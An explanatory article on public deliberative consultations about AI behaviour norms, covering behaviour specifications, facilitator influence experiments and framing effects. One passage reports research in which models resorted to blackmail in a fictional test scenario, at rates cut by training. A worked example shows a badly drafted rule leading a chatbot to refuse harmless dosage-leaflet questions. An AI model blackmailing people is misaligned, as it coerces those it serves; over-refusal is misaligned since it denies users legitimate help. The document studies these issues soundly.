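# Facilitator influence and group polarization in deliberative consultations on AI norms

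## What is a deliberative consultation on AI norms?

A deliberative consultation is an organised process in which members of the public learn about a question, discuss it and report their views to a decision-making body. In a consultation on AI norms, the question is how AI systems should behave, and that body is usually a government or the company that builds the systems. A norm here is a statement of how an AI system should behave in some kind of situation, for example that a chatbot should not tell a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Siu (2025) reported in *Let the Public Govern AI* that Meta has held such consultations with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and that Microsoft, Oracle and others have since joined an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents.

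The views people express at the end of a discussion can depend on who led it, who else took part, and how the organisers phrased the question. The size of these effects matters if those views then shape how a widely used model behaves.

### Behaviour specifications

Norms from a consultation affect a model mainly through its behaviour specification, a document that states how the model should act. The two best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026.

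OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor outside software developers can override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. Worked examples show how to apply them. For instance, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and demanding an ethical justification first would break the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

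OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. The constitution explains at length the reasons behind each value and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic treats it as the final authority over all other training and instructions, but also keeps more specific guidelines under it, including some on medical advice. A norm that the public proposes could therefore end up in the main document or in the specific guidelines, which get much less attention.

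The text affects a model only once developers turn it into training data. The oldest method is Constitutional AI, which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises in two stages. Developers first train the model on answers revised against excerpts from the document. They then use reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which feedback based on the document replaces feedback from human raters. Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to generate documents about it, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models.

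This can change behaviour a good deal. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate at which a model resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The training material had nothing to do with that scenario. (The experiment mixed the documents with the stories, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the constitution's wording.)

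"Deliberative alignment" has a confusingly similar name, but it is a method for training models and involves no members of the public. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a model trained this way learns to identify the relevant safety policy and reason over it before answering.

Developers also test models against the text. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) picked out 225 important clauses of the Model Spec and built 596 short test conversations around them. A grading model reads the Spec, the tested model's answer and a short scoring note, then marks the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median mark is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%. The gap is partly because OpenAI changed the Spec after training GPT-4o.

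The grader marks answers against the clause as written, so the wording matters, but it doesn't settle everything. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) cites research in which human and AI annotators kept considerable discretion even with a detailed specification.

### Why developers ask the public

The usual argument for consulting the public is about legitimacy. Siu objects that a small group of people settles rules for AI behaviour that affect millions behind closed doors. Beltoft and colleagues adopt the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's stricter standard, that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that written specifications make public scrutiny easier, because people can read and debate a list of principles in a way that they cannot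 debate thousands of individual ratings by hired workers.

Developers also lack knowledge that the public has. OpenAI holds that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make when values conflict. A company's staff also cannot learn from engineering skill how someone who lives three hours from a clinic weighs a risky answer against no answer. Ordinary polls are of limited help because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, they give only broad indications of what people think about competing proposals.

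Beltoft and colleagues argue that users' views about what is harmful or respectful vary with social position, and that a document that hides this disagreement still favours one side. They propose marking a provision as "contested" when disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group of people, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The document would then keep the minority wording alongside the main wording. A consultation could show which disagreements meet these criteria, provided that the discussion itself does not pressure people to agree.

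None of this obliges a company to consult a cross-section of the public, or to do what the public asks. For *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic spoke with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, who bring expertise but are not a random sample. A Lawfare article left open whether outside examiners of Claude's constitution will have any real authority to amend it. Beltoft and colleagues add the harder problem that whoever designs the procedure has already decided, without democratic authorisation, value-laden questions such as whom to invite and how to resolve disputes.

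The legitimacy argument also depends on the reported views being the participants' own. If a facilitator or a badly framed question produced them, the consultation presents someone else's opinion as the public's.

### The main formats

A facilitator is the person or software that runs a group discussion. Organisers choose among consultation formats, which differ in whether participants hold a discussion and in what they submit at the end.

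| Format | Do people talk together? | Who facilitates? | What is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Poll | Yes, in small groups | A trained person or software in each group | Private answers to the same questionnaire, before and after |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes, over several days | Usually a professional team | An agreed text of recommendations |
| Facilitated focus group | Yes, usually for an hour or two | A researcher with a list of questions | A researcher's account of what people said |
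| Opinion-voting platform | No, they vote on one another's statements | Nobody, though organisers may write opening statements and screen new ones | Private votes |
| Individual survey | No | Nobody | Private answers |

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, a random, representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in structured small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The aim is to find out what the wider public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue properly.

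A citizens' assembly also uses random selection, expert hearings and debate, but it ends in a text that members have to agree on. The Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in the US state of Oregon, is a similar process on a smaller scale. Knobloch and Gastil (2021), in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, studied fifteen of these reviews. In each, 20 to 24 people spent four or five days considering a measure that was about to go to a public vote. With facilitators' help, they wrote a one-off statement for other voters setting out the key findings and the arguments on both sides.

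Participants who stay silent while the group settles on a view can still register dissent in a private questionnaire. If the consultation instead produces an agreed text, they can record dissent only if the organisers provide a way to do so, and the need to agree gives the group a practical reason to converge. Focus groups produce neither private answers nor an agreed text, so the result depends heavily on whoever writes the account.

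Opinion-voting platforms and individual surveys involve no discussion, so they aren't strictly deliberative, but developers use them for the same purpose. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 people on the platform Polis for Collective Constitutional AI, and in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) a similar number of people ranked chatbot answers on their own. These formats avoid group pressure, but participants lose the chance to hear objections they hadn't thought of.

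### One norm, from question to specification

Suppose a developer wants a rule on when its chatbot should refuse to give medical advice, and commissions a Deliberative Poll. The stages in this example are typical.

The company's policy team begins by setting the remit, which is the question the consultation has to answer and its limits. The team chooses "When should the assistant refuse to give advice about medicines?" Asking about refusal encourages people to argue about how much to refuse, though some would rather discuss how the chatbot could help safely.

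To recruit participants, a polling firm writes to several thousand randomly chosen adults and selects a group of 240 that matches the census by age, sex, region and education. People who accept may still differ from those who decline in ways the census doesn't record, such as how much they trust technology or doctors.

The participants then receive a briefing booklet, and a panel of experts takes questions. If the booklet opens with a story about an overdose and leaves out patients who cannot get a doctor's appointment, caution will look like the only informed position.

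The 240 people split into 24 small groups. In one group, a woman who looks after her elderly mother says the chatbot should tell her the standard dose printed on the leaflet but should not tell her to change the dose her mother's doctor set. Her group may move away from this view for reasons unrelated to its merits, perhaps because the facilitator dwells on stories of harm, because most members arrived in favour of refusal, or because nobody likes to contradict a retired surgeon in the group.

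In the next step, recording, the note-taker writes, "Group felt the chatbot should not advise on doses." This short note omits the carer's distinction, and the closing questionnaire will recover it only if one of its items happens to cover it.

Synthesis turns the records of discussion or votes into a short list of written norms. Here an analyst, with a language model's help, condenses 24 sets of notes and the questionnaire results into six sentences, one of which is "Participants want the assistant to refuse questions about dosage." Condensing can easily keep what most groups had in common and drop the conditions that only a few attached.

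The developer's lawyers, safety staff and product managers weigh the six norms against their other concerns and decide whether to adopt, postpone or reject each one. The company may adopt the norms that suit its existing plans and present the outcome as the public's choice.

Finally, someone drafts the specification text: "The assistant should not provide dosage information for prescription medicines." Even when everyone acts in good faith, a clause can cover cases that no participant intended, as this one does with the leaflet. Test-writers build prompts around the clause, the model learns to comply, and it then refuses to answer the question the carer had wanted it to answer.

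### Distortion and a change of mind

People are supposed to change their minds in a deliberative consultation. If the carer had heard a pharmacist explain that leaflet doses are unsafe for patients with kidney disease, and then decided that the chatbot should refuse after all, the process would have worked. So a shift in opinion is not in itself evidence that anything went wrong.

One way to tell whether a discussion improved or distorted a participant's opinion is to compare the opinion she reports with *v\**, the view she would hold if she had full information and had reflected on it thoroughly. Suppose opinions run from 0 (the chatbot should always answer) to 10 (it should always refuse), and a participant moves from 3 to 6 during the discussion. If her *v\** is 7, the discussion brought her closer to it. If her *v\** is 3, something moved her three points away from it. The organiser sees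 only the 3 and the 6, so the two cases look the same. An opinion that doesn't change can also be distorted. A participant who starts and finishes at 3 but has a *v\** of 7 may have been in a group where nobody raised the best argument for caution.

No one can observe *v\** directly, because nobody has full information, least of all about how people will use a chatbot two years from now. Reflection also has no natural end, so any measurement catches people at the point where the organisers stopped. Getting closer to *v\** means giving people more facts and more time, but somebody has to select and present those facts, which reintroduces the influences in question. On matters of value there may not even be a single *v\**, since a person who hears the case for caution first could, after equally careful thought, reach a different view than if she had heard it last. *Deliberative Technology for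 Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a person's will by their final deliberate judgements of preference, and describes this definition as at best an approximation of a perhaps unknowable ideal.

Partly for this reason, scholars still disagree about what opinion change after deliberation means. According to Knobloch and Gastil, some researchers find that discussion brings opinions into line with the available knowledge or with people's underlying values, while others suspect social pressure. A common reply to the sceptics is that they often study events that were not very deliberative. Participants' own impressions don't resolve the disagreement. In the fifteen reviews, people who rated the process highly were also more satisfied and felt that they had learned more, but their ratings were less strongly linked to opinion change.

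Extra surveys during a consultation help somewhat to separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion. In 2017, a South Korean consultation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors surveyed its panel before providing any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session of discussion. According to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), support for finishing the reactors among panellists who took a side went from 57.0% to 59.3% and then to 59.2%. The overall balance therefore barely changed during the discussion, although individual panellists may have moved in opposite directions. The figures also don't show whether the materials were fair.

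Experiments can go further. Write each person's reported view as *r* = *v\** + *d*, where *d* is the distortion. Suppose that researchers assign people at random to two facilitators and keep the question, the briefing and the time the same. The average *v\** should then be equal in both sets of groups, apart from chance, and it drops out of the comparison:

average *r* under A − average *r* under B = average *d* under A − average *d* under B

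A reliable difference between the two facilitators' groups means that at least one set of groups ended up away from its considered view, even though nobody knows what that view was. The method cannot identify which facilitator caused this, and it misses any distortion that both sets share, such as the effect of a slanted booklet.

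## How far can a facilitator move a group's conclusions?

Facilitators who argue for one side can move a group's vote a long way, by about 20 percentage points in the best-known experiment. In larger experiments where facilitators kept their opinions to themselves, how actively they intervened made no difference. The groups discussed public spending, national politics and university coursework, so applying these results to AI norms is an inference.

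### What a facilitator can do

A facilitator can influence a group most directly by stating a view. She can also influence it by choosing who speaks and for how long, answering factual questions, and reacting to what people say, for instance by nodding. Suppose the facilitator in the medical-advice consultation nods whenever someone mentions an overdose, and calls on the carer when two minutes are left. The group may come to favour refusal even though she never gave an opinion.

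A facilitator can also change what the group reports without changing what anyone thinks. Facilitators sum up the discussion, decide when the group has agreed, and in some formats write down the answer themselves. If the facilitator says, "So we all want it to stay away from doses," a carer who had drawn a distinction has to contradict the whole room to get it into the notes. Even a private questionnaire doesn't protect against a facilitator who has already persuaded her.

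Some facilitators are openly partisan. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, describe meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends its budget. One of the researchers attended weekly in early 2009 and saw facilitators interrupt, shout and manipulate the agenda. Some warned that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

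A company consulting the public about a chatbot is unlikely to hire anyone like that and more likely to hire conscientious people who depart from the plan for good reasons. This happened at the Global Assembly, an online citizens' assembly on the climate crisis with 100 members from around the world. For *Global facilitation revisited*, Morán, Stasiak and colleagues interviewed 19 of the 20 people who ran its small groups. The organisers had given them detailed scripts, and at first some facilitators read the questions word for word. Later they extended some activities, dropped others, corrected interpreters' translations and steered the conversation towards members' own families and food. They saw their job as making it safe for people to speak and making each person's opinion count.

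These interviews contain no sign that facilitators pushed a climate policy, but a facilitator who favours one side without noticing cannot report it in an interview. The interviews do show that groups following the same script can have quite different discussions. Many of the facilitators were unfamiliar with climate issues and had to study the material beforehand, and the presence of observers affected how they handled members' questions about it. Some facilitators also worried that interpreters and local helpers were answering for members or trying to sway the discussion.

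Facilitators' backgrounds vary too. In *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?*, Huttunen surveyed the 20 facilitators of a Deliberative Poll that Finland held with its parliament in 2023. They included both professionals and non-professionals. Huttunen asked how they saw their tasks, and used the inclusion of everyone in the group and of a range of opinions as the main standard of good facilitation.

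### São Tomé and Príncipe: does it matter who leads?

São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa, held a national forum on its economic priorities in 2004, following a military coup. Imai and Yamamoto describe the forum in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*. The organisers drew discussion leaders from government services and civil society organisations, sent three or four to each of 56 sites, and assigned them at random to groups of about 15 to 20 people. Each of the 148 groups answered a fixed set of questions, such as whether the government should spend money on local clinics or on hospitals.

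The political scientists Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu analysed twelve of these questions in a 2006 paper. Some leaders had run several groups, and leaders were assigned to groups at random, so a consistent difference between one leader's groups and another's was probably due to the leaders. On many of the questions, the leader's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' answers.

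That doesn't mean leaders changed the minds of a third of the participants. Humphreys and colleagues interpret the share as a lower bound on how often leaders get their way, and a simple model shows why. Suppose the leader's view becomes the group's answer in a fraction *p* of groups, while the other groups decide for themselves. Let *L* be the variance of the leaders' views and *G* the variance of the answers that groups would reach on their own. Differences between leaders then contribute *p*²*L* to the variance of the answers, and the total variance is at least *pL* + (1 − *p*)*G*. So:

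share explained by leaders ≤ *p*²*L* / (*pL* + (1 − *p*)*G*) ≤ *p*

If leaders explain a third of the variation, they must be deciding the answer in at least a third of the groups, and possibly in many more. When leaders and groups have the same average view and the same spread of views, the share of variation explained is *p*², where *p* is the share of groups in which leaders decide the answer. In that case, explaining a third of the variation means leaders decide the answer in 58% of groups.

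The same formula shows that the method misses influence when all leaders push in the same direction. If every leader preferred hospitals and dictated the answer, all 148 groups would choose hospitals. *L* would be zero, leaders would explain none of the variation, and the result would look like a national consensus.

The lower bound applies to the true share, and a share calculated from a sample tends to be larger. With 41 leaders and 148 groups, sorting the answers by leader would explain about 27% of the variation (40 divided by 147) even if no leader had any influence, so an uncorrected share of one third is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Still, Imai and Yamamoto say that Humphreys and colleagues found a significant effect of leaders, and they exempt this finding from their criticism. Every group in the forum had a leader, so researchers could compare leaders but not measure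 the effect of having one.

Humphreys and colleagues also claimed that leaders pulled groups towards their own preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They had the views of only 19 of the 41 leaders, and they collected them about a week after the meetings. By then a group might have persuaded its leader, or a leader who had failed to persuade anyone might have claimed to agree with the group's answer to look effective. Either way, the leader's recorded view would match the group's answer even though the leader had not influenced it.

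Imai and Yamamoto examined how much errors in leaders' recorded views could matter on five of the questions. Without outside information about what leaders originally thought, the data were compatible on every question with leaders pulling groups towards their views, having no effect, or pushing groups away. They then calculated what share of the recorded views could be wrong before the original conclusion became unreliable. This share was 24.6% on whether to favour primary or secondary schools and 14.2% on clinics or hospitals, but only 5.6% on whether to spend or invest a windfall and 0.2% on road improvement or public transport.

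The conclusion might reverse on three of the five questions. For example, groups chose roads between major centres over village roads 71% of the time when their leader reported preferring the major roads, and 51% of the time otherwise. In a survey before the forum, however, only 19% of citizens preferred the major roads. If leaders originally had the same preferences as these citizens, their effect on the groups was negative under some assumptions about the errors. The same comparison gives a negative effect for the questions about hospitals and the windfall. Imai and Yamamoto call the comparison with citizens tenuous and offer it mainly as an illustration.

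Humphreys and colleagues had replied to this kind of worry that the leaders would have to be both highly influential and easily swayed, and Spada and Vreeland repeat that reply. It is reasonable, but such people aren't hard to imagine. A leader with no firm opinion about roads could settle the group's answer by cutting the discussion short or summing it up badly, and a week later sincerely believe that the answer was right. So although the forum is fairly good evidence that the choice of leader affects the answer, it is poor evidence that leaders get the answer they want.

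### Yale: what happens when a facilitator takes sides?

Spada and Vreeland avoided the problem of unknown preferences by assigning views to the facilitators. 107 students on a politics course at Yale University voted on their coursework in autumn 2007. They chose between three short papers and one short paper plus one long one, and then between two kinds of exam. The result was binding on the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

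The students discussed each choice for 15 minutes in 24 small groups, each run by a graduate student, then voted by secret ballot. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned the group a neutral script or one that favoured a particular option. Facilitators with a partisan script read three statements, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. They could also nod when students agreed with the script and shake their heads when students disagreed, but could not intervene further. Neutral facilitators made only procedural remarks.

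| Share of students voting for the less popular option | Facilitator neutral | Facilitator argued for it | Facilitator argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: one short and one long paper | 17% (7 of 41) | 38% (12 of 32) | 3% (1 of 34) |
| Exam: a single cumulative final | 6% (3 of 49) | 19% (5 of 27) | 0% (0 of 31) |

In the writing vote, the facilitator's three statements and nodding more than doubled support for the long paper, a rise of 20.5 percentage points. In the exam vote, support for the popular option fell by 19.8 points when the facilitator argued against it. About 12 of those points went to the other option and the rest to "indifferent".

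Facilitators who argued for the popular option had smaller effects, mainly because there was little room for larger ones (a ceiling effect). With a neutral facilitator, 94% of students chose the popular exam, so a facilitator on that side could add at most 6 points. The rise was 3 points, which could easily have been chance. In the writing vote, where the popular option started from 83%, facilitators added 14 of the 17 points available. The small effects therefore don't show that people resist being pushed towards what most of them already want.

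An earlier version of the analysis, *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), breaks the votes down by what students had wanted before the discussion. Of those who had wanted three short papers, 5 of 25 (20%) switched when the facilitator argued for the long paper, compared with 1 of 31 (3%) under a neutral facilitator.

That version also reports that students never switched when the facilitator argued for what they already believed (0 of 58 cases), whereas 17% switched under a neutral facilitator. The comparison is misleading as evidence that facilitators can prevent changes of opinion as well as cause them, because in 53 of the 58 cases the student was already on the majority side, and students on that side hardly ever switched anyway. Judging from the published figures, only 1 in 69 did so under a neutral facilitator. Most of the 17% had been undecided or had started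 in the minority.

The 20-point figure for the writing vote has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 41 points, and even this is probably too narrow. The researchers assigned scripts to groups, and students who have just talked to each other for 15 minutes do not vote independently. Spada and Vreeland did not adjust for this, on the grounds that they had formed the groups at random. Random formation makes groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop their members from influencing each other afterwards. If, for example, a fifth of the variation in votes came from differences between groups, the interval would run from about −6 to 47 points.

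The evidence for a real effect is stronger when students' starting views are taken into account. Where the facilitator argued for the long paper, support for it rose from 4 of 32 students before the discussion to 12 afterwards. In the neutral groups, it fell from 8 of 41 to 7. Adjusting for starting views gives an estimated effect of 23 points, which would stay statistically significant after the same correction. The result in the exam vote was similar, although the first discussion may have influenced the second. The effect is therefore probably real, but the estimate of about 20 points is imprecise, and the true figure could easily be 10 or 35.

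Part of the shift may have been a sensible response to a good argument. One argument for the long paper was that students could use the short paper as a draft for it, and so would need only one idea instead of three. The professor had already given the class the information behind the scripts, but a student who had forgotten this point had a reason to reconsider. But other groups heard only the case for short papers. Chance decided which case a group heard, so at least one set of groups must have ended up away from its considered view.

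It's unclear how well results from Yale students apply to the public. Young people may be easier to persuade, though the research on age that Spada and Vreeland review is mixed, and in one study older adults were more susceptible to framing than undergraduates. The students may also have regarded a graduate-student facilitator as an expert on essays. Other conditions may have weakened the facilitators' influence. They had no power over grades and said they felt paralysed by the script, while the students cared about their coursework and understood the options. For these reasons Spada and Vreeland suspect that partisan facilitators have larger effects in ordinary communities than they did in the experiment.

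That seems plausible for facilitators who control money or favours, but it is less obvious for a stranger hired for a weekend. A choice between essay formats may also be unusually easy to influence, since few people have moral convictions about it.

### Facilitators who keep their views to themselves

Most professional facilitators would never read out a case for one side, but they may influence a group through more ordinary differences in style. Farrar, Green and colleagues tested this in the United States in 2004 and 2005. *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, covers three experiments with 3,128 people in 330 groups. In two of them, with about 2,400 participants, the researchers randomly varied how actively the facilitator intervened. Participants' opinions were the same on average whether the facilitator was active or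 passive. The participants resembled the American population in most respects, though many more of them had college degrees.

These experiments were far larger than the one at Yale, and the null result is good news for organisers. The crucial difference, Spada and Vreeland note, is that Farrar's facilitators did not express their views. An active facilitator can ask quiet members to speak, or move the group on to the next topic, without telling anyone what to think.

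However, a comparison of averages can detect only an effect that pushes most groups the same way. If half the active facilitators nudged their groups towards higher defence spending and the other half nudged theirs equally towards lower, active and passive groups would have the same average opinion, even though individual facilitators had made a difference. The São Tomé analysis looked for this variation between leaders, so the two findings are compatible.

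Other experiments suggest that a facilitator can influence a group without taking a side. According to Spada and Vreeland, Fulwider randomly assigned groups to discuss with or without a facilitator and found that people were more likely to change their opinions when there was one. This doesn't show whether the changes were for the better. A facilitator who makes sure that everyone hears the opposing case, which is largely what organisers hire facilitators to do, would also increase opinion change.

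### Which behaviours carry the effect?

The best-supported explanation is that facilitators move a group's conclusions by arguing for an option. The Yale researchers randomly assigned each group a script with accompanying gestures, and the votes moved in the direction of the script. They also checked whether some of their twelve facilitators were more persuasive than others and found no differences. Each facilitator ran only two to five groups, so the check could have missed modest differences. Still, the result suggests that the content of the statements mattered more than the facilitator's charm.

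The experiment cannot show how much each of the facilitator's behaviors mattered. A facilitator who says "I'd choose the long paper" gives an endorsement, one who says "you would need only one idea" gives a reason, and one who nods does neither explicitly. Spada and Vreeland combined all three and say their design was not meant to separate the effects, so nodding alone may have a large effect or none.

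Facilitators seem to have more influence on participants when they appear more expert. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment by Park, presented in 2012, that built on their method and found this by varying how expert the facilitator appeared. The result fits a large body of research on persuasion outside group discussions, but it comes from a single experiment on facilitators.

There is little direct evidence on the remaining behaviours. Being generally more active had no average effect in Farrar's experiments, and this presumably included deciding who speaks. The Yale experiment also varied a rule about speaking turns, with inconsistent results. Summarising, declaring agreement and writing down the answer could explain why leaders mattered in São Tomé, where each group gave one collective answer. These three behaviours could not have had much effect at Yale, where everyone voted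 in secret. But none of these experiments varied them separately, so the better evidence on stated opinions is no reason to treat them as harmless.

### Facilitators in a consultation on AI

Most people have never thought about how a chatbot should handle questions about medicines. The persuasion research that Spada and Vreeland review found that people are harder to persuade when they are motivated and understand the subject. Some studies of deliberation also found that opinions moved less on prominent issues and among better-informed participants. If facilitators could move Yale students' opinions on coursework, which the students knew well, they might move participants in an AI consultation further. Those participants are also less likely to start with majorities of 80% or 90%, so their opinions may have more room to shift.

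This prediction is uncertain for two reasons. People can have firm values that bear on a question they have never considered, as the carer does about looking after her mother. And people with weak prior views are easy for everyone to influence, including the expert panel and other group members, so a facilitator might have a larger effect in absolute terms but account for a smaller share of the total change.

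A facilitator's expertise is probably a bigger concern on AI than on most subjects. Participants will ask things like "Can it tell whether the person asking is a nurse?" A facilitator who replies "not really" has made a factual claim that may be wrong, and may have ended the discussion of a rule that treats nurses differently. If she works for the developer, or the organisers have introduced her as an AI researcher, participants have good reason to believe her. Park's result suggests that her opinions would also carry extra weight.

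The number of facilitators matters as much as the strength of each one's influence. If a partisan facilitator moves a group by 20 points, as at Yale, one such facilitator in the Deliberative Poll with 240 people in 24 groups would shift the overall result by less than 1 point. If all 24 facilitators lean in different directions, with a typical effect of 10 points each, their influences mostly cancel out and the overall result moves by about 2 points. But if all 24 lean the same way and each moves their group by 20 points, the overall result also moves by 20 points, and comparing the groups would not reveal the shift. A developer that runs a single focus group has much the same problem, since it has no other facilitator to compare with.

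Facilitators can easily come to share a leaning without anyone intending it. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professionals trained in conflict resolution may prefer consensus, and may steer groups towards it because they want participants to have a pleasant time. According to Morán and colleagues, facilitators at the Global Assembly used WhatsApp groups to tell colleagues in later time zones what had worked in earlier sessions. This helped them solve practical problems quickly, but a slanted way of explaining a question could spread the same way. Hiring every facilitator from one firm or running every group with the same software carries a similar risk.

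## How do the question, the briefing and the sponsor shape the answer?

A slanted question or briefing booklet reaches every group in a consultation, so its effect doesn't cancel out the way facilitators' differing leanings can. The organisers also choose the experts and the answer options before any participant speaks, and the sponsor usually has a say in these choices.

Experiments show that wording alone can change people's answers by 40 percentage points or more, and that discussion corrects this only under certain conditions. The effect of a whole remit is harder to measure, and the evidence comes mainly from observers at two climate assemblies and two European panels on technology, one of them about AI.

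### Two kinds of framing

Framing is the way a text or question presents an issue, when a different presentation could change people's answers. An emphasis frame makes some considerations more prominent than others. An equivalence frame states the same facts in different words.

Sniderman and Theriault (2004) reported that support for letting a hate group hold a political rally depended heavily on what the survey question emphasised. When the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85% of people were in favour, compared with 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence instead.

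The classic example of equivalence framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it in a second group, who read instead that 400 people would die under it.

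Organisers of an AI consultation could easily produce either kind of frame by accident. They can write in a booklet that an assistant answers 97% of dosage questions correctly or that it gets 3% of them wrong. Asking participants when the assistant should refuse is also nearly equivalent to asking when it should answer, since any case missing from one list belongs on the other. But participants may well treat whatever the question doesn't mention as the default. Opening the booklet with an overdose would be an emphasis frame.

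Someone's considered view shouldn't depend on whether the booklet says "97% right" or "3% wrong", so if the wording changes the answers, at least one version has distorted them. Emphasis is harder to judge, because stressing one consideration may give people a good reason they had overlooked. It becomes a problem when the booklet gives everyone that reason and leaves out the reasons on the other side.

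A proper briefing is much longer than a survey question and usually covers several sides, so its effect is probably well below 40 points. In the South Korean consultation on nuclear reactors, support across the whole panel rose by about 8 points after the presentations and study materials, largely because undecided people took a side.

### Does discussion correct a slanted frame?

Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested this in *Framing and Deliberation*, using campaign finance reform in the United States. Participants read an article that presented reform as a matter of either free speech or limiting special interests. Some then gave their opinions without discussion. Others first discussed the issue, either with people who had read the same version or in groups that mixed readers of both.

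Without discussion, people's opinions depended on which version they had read. This framing effect persisted when people discussed the issue with others who had read the same version, but discussion in mixed groups eliminated it. The effect had also faded when the researchers questioned participants again about ten days later. Druckman (2004) found in *Political Preference Formation* that mixed groups could weaken equivalence frames too.

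Participants in an ordinary consultation all read the same booklet, like the groups in which everyone had read the same article, so discussion may do little to correct a slanted one. A random sample brings a range of experience, which could partly substitute for a second booklet. The carer knows what it is like to have no pharmacist to ask, even if the briefing leaves that out. But on a question like how long an assistant should store personal data, few people will arrive with a counterargument.

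Framing effects fade, but they can still influence the result of a consultation because organisers usually collect the final answers on the last day. A norm written into a behaviour specification stays there after the participants' opinions have drifted back.

### Two climate assemblies

A remit also determines which proposals count as on topic. In *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) compared two assemblies that overlapped in 2020. Climate Assembly UK asked 108 people how the country should reach its legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The six parliamentary committees that commissioned it chose that target as its focus.

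The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate gave 150 people nine months to work out how to cut emissions by "at least 40%" from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice". The government negotiated this question with a civil society group after a planned carbon tax increase set off the Yellow Vest protests. Both remits took an emissions target as given, but "at least" allowed French members to argue for going further, and the mention of social justice put the question of who bears the costs on the agenda.

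The sessions differed even more than the questions. In the UK, expert advisers wrote most of the options in advance. Members of the group on land travel ranked three scenarios for the future, each a bundle of policies and circumstances. Their votes split evenly between two scenarios, so the final report merged them. It recommended banning sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and cutting car use by 2–5% per decade. The media widely reported this as the assembly's view, although members had never voted on those figures separately. A member who cared only about the date of the ban had to accept everything else in the bundle.

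The same members also marked whether they agreed with each of 15 travel policies, and agreement was very wide across the list. They may have liked nearly all of the policies, or their answers may reflect acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes.

Some of the experts' wording reappeared in the report as members' opinions. One slide listed the advantage "Air quality will also improve quickly", and according to the report, members suggested that "air quality will improve quickly". Demski and colleagues list seven such matches. The members may well have agreed with the slides, but a reader of the report cannot tell an opinion the members had thought through from a phrase they remembered.

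French members drafted their own measures over several sessions, suggested speakers, and had the final say on the wording after lawyers commented. The working document kept members' text, experts' comments and facilitators' notes visibly separate. Members also had time to return to an idea. In the consumption group, regulating advertising had the lowest average priority of eight measures at the third session. By the end, it had become a package that included a ban on advertising the most polluting products, and 89.6% of the full assembly voted for it.

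The UK assembly made 50 recommendations, most of them preferences among the experts' options. The French one produced 149 measures, some more far-reaching, such as a proposed law on ecocide (severe destruction of the environment).

Participants can go beyond their remit to some extent. British members made fairness a key principle even though their question never mentioned it, perhaps because experts had raised it. In the final session they could also propose their own statements, and 39 passed. But they had received no further evidence to develop these, and most of the statements repeated earlier points. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed to win a majority. This is weak evidence that informed people oppose a faster target, because the organisers had provided no evidence for one.

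The French design also closed off options. Members had to vote on whole blocks of measures, a rule the steering committee announced late. The organisers removed a planned discussion of the carbon tax after some members objected, and it is unclear whether the rest agreed. Several people in the consumption group wanted to discuss economic growth itself but never got a structured way to do so.

It's hard to say how much of the difference in recommendations came from the remits and session designs. The assemblies were in different countries and ran for different lengths of time. The French organisers also did not select members by their attitude to climate change, so the convention was somewhat keener on climate policy than the French public. Demski and colleagues' comparison is reflective rather than systematic, and they could not attend the UK votes. The merged scenarios and copied phrases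 are firmer evidence, because they link particular parts of the UK report to the organisers' choices without the comparison with France.

### Briefings and experts on technology

Speakers can influence an assembly through delivery and repetition as well as what they know. Demski and colleagues cite research on Ireland's citizens' assembly which found that speakers' clarity, and how often they mentioned a proposal, helped explain which climate policies members adopted.

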